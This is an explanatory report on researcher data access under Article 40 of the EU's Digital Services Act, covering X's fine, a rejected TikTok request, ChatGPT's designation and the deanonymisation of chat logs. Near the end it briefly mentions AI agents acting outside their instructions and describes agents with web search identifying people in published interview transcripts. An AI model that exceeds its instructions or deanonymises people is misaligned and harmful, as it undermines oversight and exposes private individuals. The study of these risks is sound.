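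Heiss and Freiling (2026) argue in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that researchers who rely on platforms' internal records are more dependent on companies than those who study food or medicines, who can often generate their own data. A nutritionist who falls out with a drinks company can still buy the drink and test it. Platform researchers have no substitute for the internal records, so they may hesitate to publish something the company will dislike for fear of losing access.

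King and Persily were already asking regulators to make platforms share data with academics when Facebook released the full links dataset in 2020. The EU later required this of the largest platforms through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

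## How Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act opens platform data

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they average more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There were about 25 of these in September 2026, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). They include Facebook, TikTok and X, and ChatGPT was recently added as a search engine.

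Article 40 obliges these companies to share data with researchers, whereas Facebook's earlier partnerships were voluntary. The rules are fairly strong as written, but by mid-September 2026, almost four years after the EU adopted the Act, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data.

### Who can ask for what

Article 40(1) lets regulators demand the data they need to check that a company is obeying the Act. These regulators are the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. Each EU country has a Coordinator, which supervises online services. Regulators may use the data only to check compliance, so Article 40(1) does not directly give researchers access to it.

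Article 40(12) covers data that people can already see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the company, which must give access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. This access is useful even though the data are public, because a study may need millions of posts and companies often block software that collects them.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, and only vetted researchers can get access to them. A Digital Services Coordinator, not the company, decides which researchers qualify.

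The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists the conditions for access. Anyone seeking public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, be able to keep the data secure, and request only what the research needs. Vetted researchers, who can request internal data, must also belong to a research organisation, show that the project serves the purposes set out in the Act, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Charities and campaign groups that do not qualify as research organisations can therefore study public data but not internal data.

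Most very large services have their EU base in Ireland, as the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions on access. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator tells researchers to consider whether public data would be enough before they apply for non-public data.

### What counts as a systemic risk

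Researchers can use Article 40 only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The Act explains the term with a list instead of a definition:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of children;
- harm to public debate, elections or public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

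Vetted researchers can also study whether a company's measures against these risks work. A study of whether a video app worsens eating disorders would clearly qualify, but a study of how slang spreads through comments probably would not.

X tried to read the list much more narrowly. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives the example of an American who collects posts about elections in many countries to study organised manipulation. X would have objected that the project was not exclusively about the EU, and that it concerned how bad actors used X rather than how X itself worked. The Commission rejected both arguments when it fined X in December 2025. It held that research on how people use a service counts, and that a study may look beyond the EU if this helps to explain a risk within it. Marsh and Seiling, who both work for projects that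 press for or monitor researcher access, welcome this reading but still find the concept unclear.

### One application from start to finish

The Act left the procedure for non-public data to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. Suppose a psychologist at a Spanish university suspects that a video app with its EU base in Ireland steers teenagers who watch dieting clips towards more extreme ones. She wants to know which videos the app recommended to a sample of teenage users over six months, and which of those the teenagers watched.

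She opens an account on the Commission's DSA data access portal and reads the app's data catalogue. Every very large service must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, with suggested ways for researchers to access them. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had no such list. The catalogue need not be complete, and she can ask for data it leaves out. She may well need to, since Weller described the catalogues published so far as superficial.

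Her application must prove that she belongs to a research organisation, broadly a non-profit body whose main purpose is research. She declares that she has no commercial interest in the project and gives details of its funding, including the amount. She explains why she needs these data for this period, what harm a leak could cause, and how she will prevent it. Viewing histories are personal data, so she also needs a legal basis for using them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. To show that she has considered the risks, she can submit a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of how the project might harm the people in the data.

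She can apply to the Spanish Coordinator or directly to the Irish one. The Spanish Coordinator would forward her application with an initial assessment, but the Irish Coordinator decides, and has 80 working days from the date she applied. In justified cases it can take longer if it gives her its reasons and a new date, and the regulation doesn't limit the extension.

If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends the app's operator a reasoned request, a formal demand that states what data the operator must provide, in what form, by when, and when access ends. The regulator also publishes a summary on the portal, where later applicants can see what kind of request succeeded.

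Under Article 40, the platform's provider can ask the regulator to amend a request for data only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would create a serious weakness in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case, the provider must propose another way to meet the researcher's needs.

The app might argue that six months of recommendations would let a competitor work out how its algorithm ranks videos. The regulator would consider how likely and serious that harm is, and whether the safeguards already in the request would prevent it. The Commission explains in its introductory notes to the regulation that commercial considerations may justify changing how a company provides data but do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator might therefore have the psychologist work in a secure environment instead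 of receiving files.

If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator does not have to take part, and if the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point. The time limits, including the two 15-day periods that Article 40 itself sets, are as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the company has its EU base | 80 working days, extendable |
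| Ask for an amendment | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Both | 40 working days at most |

A company that used every step could make the process last 145 working days plus 30 calendar days. That is nearly eight months, assuming the regulator meets its deadline and nobody sues. The psychologist could probably wait that long, but a researcher who spots suspicious activity a month before an election would have to rely on public data until long after the vote.

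### How researchers receive the data

The Coordinator chooses the form of access case by case. The company may send files to the researchers, or the researchers may work in a secure environment run by the company or an outside organisation. The operator must give each researcher a personal login, keep records of what they do, and provide enough computing power for the project. If the company runs the environment, its staff might learn from those records what a critic is investigating before she publishes, so an outside operator would be better for research that could embarrass the company.

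Companies must also supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain each field, and changelogs, which list and date changes to a system. A changelog would have shown readers of the 2020 election studies when Meta altered its ordinary feeds. Companies may not dictate which standard software researchers use or when researchers must delete the data, unless the reasoned request includes such a rule.

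The regulation gives companies no right to approve a paper before publication. But when a Coordinator sets the terms of access, it considers any confidentiality agreement the researcher has proposed, and a badly drafted agreement could still give the company a right to review the paper first.

The regulation does not require anyone to check that the data are complete. Vetted researchers could unknowingly analyze data with missing records, as users of Facebook's links data did. A regulator could investigate using its own powers under Article 40(1), but it would first need a reason to suspect that data were missing.

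### What companies and researchers mean by "data"

Neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies benefit from this gap. A floating signifier, a concept from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, is a term that rival groups define differently. She finds that companies take "data" to mean anonymised totals in ready-made datasets. Many scholars use the word more broadly, especially those who study texts and images closely instead of counting them.

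Under the companies' reading, the app could send the psychologist a table of average viewing times by age group. The table might show that teenagers watch more dieting clips than adults, but it wouldn't answer her question, which was whether individual teenagers moved from mild clips to extreme ones.

The European Commission's notes to the regulation support the broader reading. Their examples of data that researchers can request include each user's history of what they saw and did, networks of relationships between users, and records of how a company moderates content. Meta refused to give network data to one of the 2020 teams, but a vetted researcher could now request such data through a regulator. The examples also include the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows users different versions of a feature and compares their behavior.

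These notes help regulators and courts interpret the rules but are not binding, so a company could still contest them. They also allow for cases where a company does not have the data because the data do not exist. It seems, then, that researchers can ask for the results of experiments a company has already run but cannot make it run a new one. Feed experiments like those of 2020 would still need a company's cooperation.

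Article 40 less clearly covers documents, such as a company's internal instructions to its moderators. These may explain more about what the company removes than any table of removals, but they are not a dataset in the usual sense. The notes mention data on moderation "systems and processes", which arguably includes them. According to Weller, companies differ over which data are public. Researchers need to know how a company classifies its data before they start, because they must ask the company for public data and a regulator for the rest.

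### Privacy and security objections

While the rules were being developed, companies argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data. This is a good reply for public posts but a weaker one for private viewing histories. The companies' worry also has some basis, because an academic used a personality quiz to collect the Facebook data that reached Cambridge Analytica.

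The delegated regulation deals with this mainly by making researchers prove in advance that they can protect the data. It also weakens an argument Facebook used against Social Science One, that EU privacy law prevented the company from sharing data on individuals. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data when it has a legal obligation to do so. According to the Commission's notes, Article 40(4) creates such an obligation for whatever processing is necessary to answer a reasoned request. The notes extend this to especially sensitive data, such as health data, on grounds of substantial public interest. The company must still follow the GDPR's other rules, and researchers need their own legal basis.

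The EU's privacy regulators, acting jointly through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), have since issued guidance on how the two laws fit together. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, covers matters such as advertising, recommendations and the protection of minors. It advises that a company that identifies systemic risks in its service will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment could help researchers, since it should describe what personal data the service uses and what might go wrong.

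### Much interest and few applications

Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers in the second quarter of 2025, before the system opened, about their needs, their readiness and the barriers they faced. Matheson cites survey evidence of strong interest among researchers in requesting non-public data.

*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports only 49 applications across all Coordinators by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened. Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects including illegal content, advertising and AI features. Surveys probably exaggerate demand, because people who answer a questionnaire about data access tend to want data, and expressing interest takes much less work than writing an application. Some researchers may also have been waiting to see how the first applicants fared.

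In the talk that Bruns reported on 16 September 2026, Weller said that no application for non-public data had yet been approved. By then, the normal deadline of 80 working days had passed even for applications submitted on 19 May, so each of the 49 had presumably failed, been withdrawn, or run late. The YODA Project, by contrast, approved most of the early proposals it received for clinical trial data.

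The comparison is a little unfair to the Coordinators. They have to consider unfamiliar data about people who never agreed to take part in research, as trial patients do. A company may also challenge their decisions in court, and most of the work falls on one regulator in a fairly small country.

Comparing several platforms adds to that work because, as Weller noted, researchers must submit a separate application for each. A study of how one false rumour spread across Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube would need four applications, and a single refusal could spoil the comparison.

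### The rejected request for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes what went wrong with one of the first applications. They and a colleague requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team was a legal scholar and two computer scientists from two Dutch universities. Two of the three had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work, so they knew the law far better than most applicants would.

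They wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which political livestreams and hidden payments to influencers seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost on TikTok. The Act lists harm to elections as a systemic risk, and the Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok over this election. The team asked for some public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply, as well as non-public material, including posts that users had reported, records of sharing outside the app, and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

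The team applied through the Dutch Coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the case. They later learned that the Dutch assessment was only an opinion and that Irish law applied, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers;
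- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- justified the data and the period they had asked for;
- explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data in doing so.

All three worked full time at universities, but they failed the first condition because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Their security plans followed the standards that had won them earlier research grants, but the regulator required more. The regulator listed every condition as unmet except the disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research, so it apparently accepted that the project was about a systemic risk.

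TikTok had no part in this decision because the application failed before the company had to say whether it objected to anything. The case therefore shows how demanding the regulator is, but not how strongly a platform would resist. Several of the five faults look fixable, and a request for translated documents would have resolved at least one. Coordinators may have become more helpful since then, as Weller described them going through several rounds with applicants.

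Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the rejection. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, which other academics would judge, when it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also think they applied too early, before regulators had explained what they wanted. On 20 February, the day after the rejection, MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that the Irish regulator had published guidance for applicants.

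Even a successful applicant may have trouble publishing. Peer reviewers may want to see the data, but a vetted researcher may be unable to show it to anyone outside the team. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that the most sensitive research may need new forms of review. A reviewer could rerun the code in the secure environment, though the Coordinator would have to approve the reviewer as well.

The team still supports strict safeguards. This is partly right, since the data could reveal how to manipulate an election as well as how someone did it. But this experienced team fell short on five conditions, so a small university with no specialist lawyers will find it hard to apply at all.

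### X's fine and access to public data

The rules on public data have been in force since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The rest of the fine concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

The Commission's reasons became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy of the decision and called it proof of censorship. The decision's section on researchers has little to do with removing posts, and draws on interviews and exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts. Marsh and Seiling summarise the Commission's findings.

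For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and did not approve any. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the applications part-time. X often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply, while giving researchers two weeks to answer its questions.

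X also turned away researchers who lived outside the EU, and steered rejected applicants towards paid access. Successful applicants received access equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month or more. The Commission decided that charging for access unlawfully restricts research if there is no dedicated alternative, and that companies may not refuse researchers merely because they live outside the EU or have no institution behind them. It found X's limits on the amount of data too strict, but found no breach in how long access lasted.

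The part of the decision on scraping (using software to copy information from web pages) may be the most useful to researchers. X's terms of service banned scraping. The Commission held that such a ban is "in direct contradiction with" Article 40(12) when it applies to researchers who meet the conditions. They do not need X's permission beforehand, since waiting for it could cause the undue delay that the Act forbids. X may still detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify before continuing.

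This gives researchers some protection against what happened to NYU's Ad Observatory, whose accounts Facebook disabled in 2021. It might not have protected the Observatory itself, which copied advertisements from volunteers' feeds, because a company could argue that a personal feed is not public. The decision is also addressed only to X, and EU courts can overrule the Commission's interpretation. But other companies now know how the Commission is likely to judge them.

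X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up a plan for free access, faster decisions, larger data quotas on request, and new terms of service. Marsh and Seiling expect companies to change their reasons for refusing access. For example, a company that can no longer reject a researcher for living outside the EU may instead decide that her data protection plan is inadequate. It remains unclear how a researcher should challenge such a decision. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency invites researchers to report refusals to a Coordinator or the Commission. But the Commission looks for patterns of violations and will not rule on individual cases, so a report may help later researchers more than the one who filed it.

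The Commission has also acted against AliExpress, Meta and TikTok. AliExpress, an online marketplace, made commitments in 2025 that included giving researchers access to public data, and the Commission made them binding. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access. Both companies can respond before any final decision, and the preliminary findings do not themselves impose fines.

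Meta has since settled a different part of its case. *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (European Commission, 30 November 2026) covers how people report illegal posts and appeal against moderation decisions, but not researchers' access. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission is still investigating Meta's lack of an effective real-time tool for outsiders to follow public debate and elections. The Commission told Stroebele Romero that Meta had not yet offered strong enough commitments on this.

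## What Article 40 will reach at ChatGPT and other AI services

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first generative AI service under the Act's strictest rules. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* web page, updated in November, gives 185.6 million for the six months to September, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

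The added duties apply from January 2027, so no researcher has yet received data from OpenAI by this route. OpenAI's November page lists contacts for authorities and users but none for researchers. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, but OpenAI has said it is preparing to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary provides ChatGPT search in the EU, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide which researchers get non-public data.

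How much data researchers can ask for depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. People use ChatGPT to search the web, but also to draft emails, write code and talk about their problems, often without any search.

### Why a chatbot can count as a search engine

The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". The Commission has published only brief reasoning for why ChatGPT meets this definition. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as saying that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies.

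Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT performs the same task as Google when it searches, but presents the results differently. It draws on outside search providers and writes one answer with links to the pages it used. Some websites block ChatGPT, but the words "in principle" in the definition of a search engine allow for gaps, and Google also indexes only a fraction of the web. They also cite the introductory text of the EU's AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into one answer as a possible search engine. Google and Bing now place written answers above their links, so a definition that required a list of links would soon fit them badly too.

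Szczepanski (2026), in *ChatGPT under the DSA*, objects that the EU designed the Act for the public circulation of other people's content, and that it could be used to supervise private conversations. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, agrees that some of the rules fit poorly, because a chatbot writes its own content. He still finds the designation defensible, since the Act's definition of a search engine is not tied to a format and many people use chatbots as search engines.

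Mast seems right about answers based on a live search. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that the knowledge stored in the model works much like an index even without a search. This is harder to accept, because a model that answers from memory isn't searching any websites, and Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that the Act's rule for counting a search engine's users refers to "indexed" information.

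The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out that this label might have implied that OpenAI merely hosts what its own model writes, because the law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

### Search only, or chat as well?

A very large service must assess the systemic risks from its design, use and "related systems". Article 40(4) ties vetted researchers' data access to those risks, so it does not cover ordinary chat if the risk assessment does not.

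Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating chat as a related system in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. ChatGPT's design supports this view, because the software determines when to search, and one conversation can include answers that use search and answers that don't. Suppose a teenager spends twenty messages describing how hopeless she feels, and ChatGPT searches the web only when she asks for a helpline number. If the designation covers only search, researchers could study the answer with the number but not the twenty earlier replies. OpenAI could also reduce what the law covers by making ChatGPT search less often.

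The argument that only ChatGPT's search is covered starts with the label the Commission chose and its user count, which includes only users of search. Snapchat is also a precedent, which Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention. The Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service, so one app can apparently contain both a designated service and one not subject to the strictest rules. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, suggests that a request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, fall outside the strongest duties. She has asked the Commission to clarify.

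The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists harm to minors and to mental well-being among the risks to assess. The same sentence covers Reddit and Roblox, so it reveals little about ChatGPT in particular, even though those risks seem to fit chat. The full decision might be more specific, but the Commission had not published it when Mast commented in early September.

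Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts. If that is about right, a search-only reading of Article 40 would exclude more than half of prompts. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even then, researchers could still examine how OpenAI designs and trains the model, since this affects the answers people get when they search.

### A request about election news

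Suppose a political scientist wants to know which news sources ChatGPT cites when people ask about a national election. For each answer, she needs the date, country, language and model version, the pages ChatGPT retrieved, the pages it cited, and whether the user clicked on any of them. Without the list of retrieved pages, she couldn't tell whether the search missed a newspaper or ChatGPT retrieved it but didn't cite it. She also needs the total number of election answers to calculate citation rates.

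Two of the Act's systemic risks apply: harm to elections and public debate, and harm to media pluralism, which the Act lists among fundamental rights. Clicks matter for media pluralism because a citation may bring a newspaper hardly any readers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) quotes an estimate that people click through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. The estimate comes through a publishers' association, which has an interest in a high number, but researchers could use OpenAI's records to confirm or correct it.

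The dispute over chat probably wouldn't block this request, at least for answers that used a search. OpenAI could still object that the data would expose trade secrets, such as how ChatGPT ranks sources or the terms of its contracts with search providers and publishers. It might add that propagandists could use the ranking to get their sites cited. The regulator could respond by keeping the detailed records in a secure environment and letting the researcher publish only totals for each news site. It should be reluctant to leave out publishers that supply content to OpenAI under contract, because whether ChatGPT favours them is one of the more important questions.

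She would need to read very few private conversations. OpenAI's software could pick out the election questions, but she should check a sample of its choices, which means reading some of what users wrote. Google faces a similar problem when it shares search data with rivals in the EU. According to PPC Land, one safeguard is to include a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide have entered it. That works for "election date", but few people write the same three-sentence prompt, so with ChatGPT the rule would remove most of what she wanted to check. It would be better to let her read a small sample in a secure environment.

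She could also put a fixed list of election questions to ChatGPT every day and record the sources it cites. This would show how the citations change, but not what real voters ask. Article 40(12) might protect such a test. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the provision covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Little on ChatGPT is public in the way a post on X is, apart from the customised versions of the chatbot that users build and list for others. It is unclear whether an answer written on demand counts. If it does, OpenAI could hardly use its terms of service to forbid the test, given the Commission's view of X's ban on scraping.

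### A request about distressed minors

Suppose a child psychiatrist wants to know how ChatGPT responds when people under 18 tell it they are desperate, and whether its responses get worse over months of use. He needs their conversations, the model version, any safety flags, and a code that links each minor's conversations over time. To work out how common such conversations are, he also needs the number of minors using ChatGPT. The systemic risks he would be studying are harm to minors and to mental well-being. He could also study whether OpenAI's protective measures work, for example by checking how often ChatGPT suggests a crisis line.

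OpenAI's most obvious objection would be that these conversations aren't searches. That objection is not one of the two grounds on which a company can ask the regulator to amend a request. Matheson notes that a company which thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits. A request like this one could therefore become the test case on chat in an Irish court.

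OpenAI could also say that it doesn't have all the data. It knows some users' ages only from what they have told it, and teenagers lie about their age. It could offer conversations from accounts it believes belong to minors, but the psychiatrist would need to know how it identifies them. OpenAI might also argue that disclosing details of its safety classifiers would help people evade them. That concern is fair, but he needs to know what the classifiers flagged, not how they work.

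Somebody would have to read private conversations for this study. Software can count how often ChatGPT mentions a helpline, but a reply can mention one and still encourage a boy to hide his feelings from his parents. The psychiatrist might use software to count the mentions in all the relevant conversations and read a few hundred himself in a secure environment. That would still be a serious intrusion, because neither the teenagers nor their parents agreed to it, and the conversations can identify people even without names.

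If chat turns out not to be covered, he could ask for conversations only where ChatGPT searched the web. That would miss many of the cases he cares about most, in which a teenager uses ChatGPT as a confidant, as Adam Raine's family says Adam did. He could also ask for results from OpenAI's own safety experiments, since Mast notes that chatbot developers test their services under laboratory conditions. He wouldn't need any teenager's messages for this, but the results might not match what happens in real use.

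The AI Act is unlikely to fill the gap. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, but according to The Next Web, the official focus is on dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot may fall outside both laws.

### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, has already tried to use Article 40(4) to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Google Search is a designated search engine, so the request does not depend on whether a chatbot counts as one.

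AlgorithmWatch applied through the German Coordinator in October 2025, in the first week of the new rules, according to its article *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* It asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It fears that news sites will lose the visitors who keep them in business. It had made an earlier request, about chatbots and the 2024 European elections, before the procedure existed.

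AlgorithmWatch wants aggregate figures, so nobody would have to read individual users' searches, but the figures would be hard to interpret. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were almost half as likely to click on a link as those who did not. But Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions, which lead to fewer clicks anyway. If Google has run experiments that turned summaries off for randomly chosen users, those results would be far more informative. Google might refuse access, citing commercial secrecy, in which case AlgorithmWatch expects the regulator to mediate.

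Published accounts differ on how far AlgorithmWatch's request has got. The group's pages describe only a request, but Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that it was "already using" vetted access. They were probably describing the request loosely, because regulators had not approved any application for non-public data by mid-September.

The German Coordinator received eight applications in 2025, the first within 24 hours, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste, 2026). Applicants withdrew six because they had chosen the easier route for public data. The Coordinator forwarded only one application, on 29 December, to the country where the platform is based, after the applicant had withdrawn and revised it. The report doesn't name applicants, but this application may well be AlgorithmWatch's, since the figures AlgorithmWatch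 wants from Google are not public. If so, it took two months just to reach the regulator that decides.

### Grok, Gemini, Claude and business use

An AI model can also come under the Act as part of a service that the Commission has already designated, as Grok does on X. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been "integrated into a social media, as Grok is". X therefore has to consider Grok when it assesses the platform's risks, and The Irish Times reports that the Commission is already investigating the chatbot under the Act. Grok's replies to public posts are also public, so researchers can request them under Article 40(12), but they would need vetted access for private chats. Grok's separate app is a less certain case, because people can use it without visiting X.

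The same reasoning applies to Google's Gemini models when they write answers inside Google Search. The Gemini app is a separate product, which the Commission would presumably have to designate before Article 40 applied to it. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow ChatGPT once they have enough users. Until the Gemini app is designated, a vetted researcher could request data on how a Gemini model answers a medical question in Google Search but not in the app.

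Claude can search the web too, but the Commission has not designated it. Anthropic would come under Article 40 only if Claude qualified as a search engine or platform and passed the user threshold.

Business and API use fits the Act's definitions less well. A hospital tool that sends a doctor's notes to a model to be tidied up isn't searching the web, and the doctor is using the hospital's software, not ChatGPT. A search product that a developer built on OpenAI's API might legally count as a search engine, but it would need 45 million users of its own before Article 40 could apply. The hospital or developer may also control the records, so researchers might not be able to get them from OpenAI.

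The threshold is based on the number of people who use a service, so it suits AI agents poorly. A coding agent with 100,000 business users could carry out millions of tasks a month and remain far below the threshold. Researchers who want to know how often agents act outside their instructions are therefore unlikely to get the agents' action logs through Article 40, however broadly the Commission interprets ChatGPT's designation.

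## How conversation logs identify people, and the ChatGPT logs disclosed in court

Researchers who obtain chat logs, under Article 40 or otherwise, will probably receive them with the names removed. This protects users less than it seems to, because what they write about can also identify them.

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. OpenAI (2025) cited the episode in a court filing against the Times, which is suing it for copyright infringement and had demanded millions of ChatGPT conversations. The identification shows that deleting names was not enough to keep every user anonymous, though it doesn't show how many others the reporters could have identified.

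Ordinary details can be rare in combination. Suppose a chatbot user in a town of 50,000 adults mentions that she is a nurse, has twins and grew up in Portugal. If one adult in 200 is a nurse, 250 people fit the first detail. If one in 50 of those has twins, five remain. If one in 20 of those grew up in Portugal, the expected number who fit all three is 0.25. The user herself fits, so she is probably the only one. Software that deletes names, phone numbers and addresses would leave all three details in place.

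### AI agents and Anthropic's interviews

Matching such details to a person used to take patience and some expertise. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether AI agents had made it easy. In December 2025 Anthropic had published transcripts, with some details redacted, of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists, who had each described a recent research project. Of these scientists, 24 mentioned a published work, and agents with web search found the specific work for six of them, or 4.8% of all 125. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

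Finding the publication doesn't always identify the interviewee, because a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Li had no list of the interviewees' real names, so the six matches depend on a careful comparison of each transcript with the publication. The AI model's confidence was just as high in a seventh case, but Li rejected the match because the scientist's main project still seemed to be under review. That scientist will be easier to identify once the paper appears, so the risk of identifying someone from a transcript may grow after its release.

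*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews and produced 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. As in the earlier test, there were no true identities to check against, so the researchers also built 822 artificial interviews around real people whose identities they knew.

Neither percentage applies directly to chat logs. The interviewer asked scientists for details that identify them, whereas many people ask a chatbot about things like recipes. But a year of one person's chats contains far more information than a single interview. Li also cites earlier research that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing AI-written text. Anyone who publishes what a chatbot wrote for them creates a public copy that others could match to the log.

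Li told Anthropic about the findings a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the transcripts and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and knew not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had only clarified the dataset's description.

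Anthropic can defend releasing these interviews more easily than it could defend releasing ordinary chats, because the participants consented. But its interviewer assured the general workers that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them, and some of the scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills. People are also bad at judging which details could identify them. For example, a scientist who leaves out her name and university may still describe her thesis.

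### Three draft tests for anonymity

The EU's privacy regulators have tried to define when data are safe from this kind of matching. They adopted the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026) on 7 July, and the public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Anthropic takes its standard for anonymous data from this draft, as explained earlier. Data that pass the draft's three tests fall outside the GDPR:

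- No Record Isolation: no combination of details belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data to another dataset about the same person. A probable match counts as well as a certain one, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. To be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights or interests, and must not simply follow from what is true of people in general.

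Suppose a company has removed the user's name from this invented message: "I'm a midwife at the island's only maternity unit, and my husband has just become head of the secondary school. My manager doesn't know I have arthritis. Help me ask for fewer night shifts."

The message fails the first test because only one midwife on the island is married to the new head teacher. It fails the second if the local newspaper reported his appointment and mentioned his wife. It fails the third because a reader can conclude that a particular woman has arthritis and is hiding it from her manager, which could affect her job. A usage report stating that many midwives ask for help with shift requests would not fail the third test. A reader might guess that she had asked too, but that guess would come from a general pattern and not from her message.

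The company could shorten the message to "A health worker with a long-term illness wants fewer night shifts." This version would probably pass all three tests, but it would omit the sentence most useful to a researcher studying what people hide from their employers.

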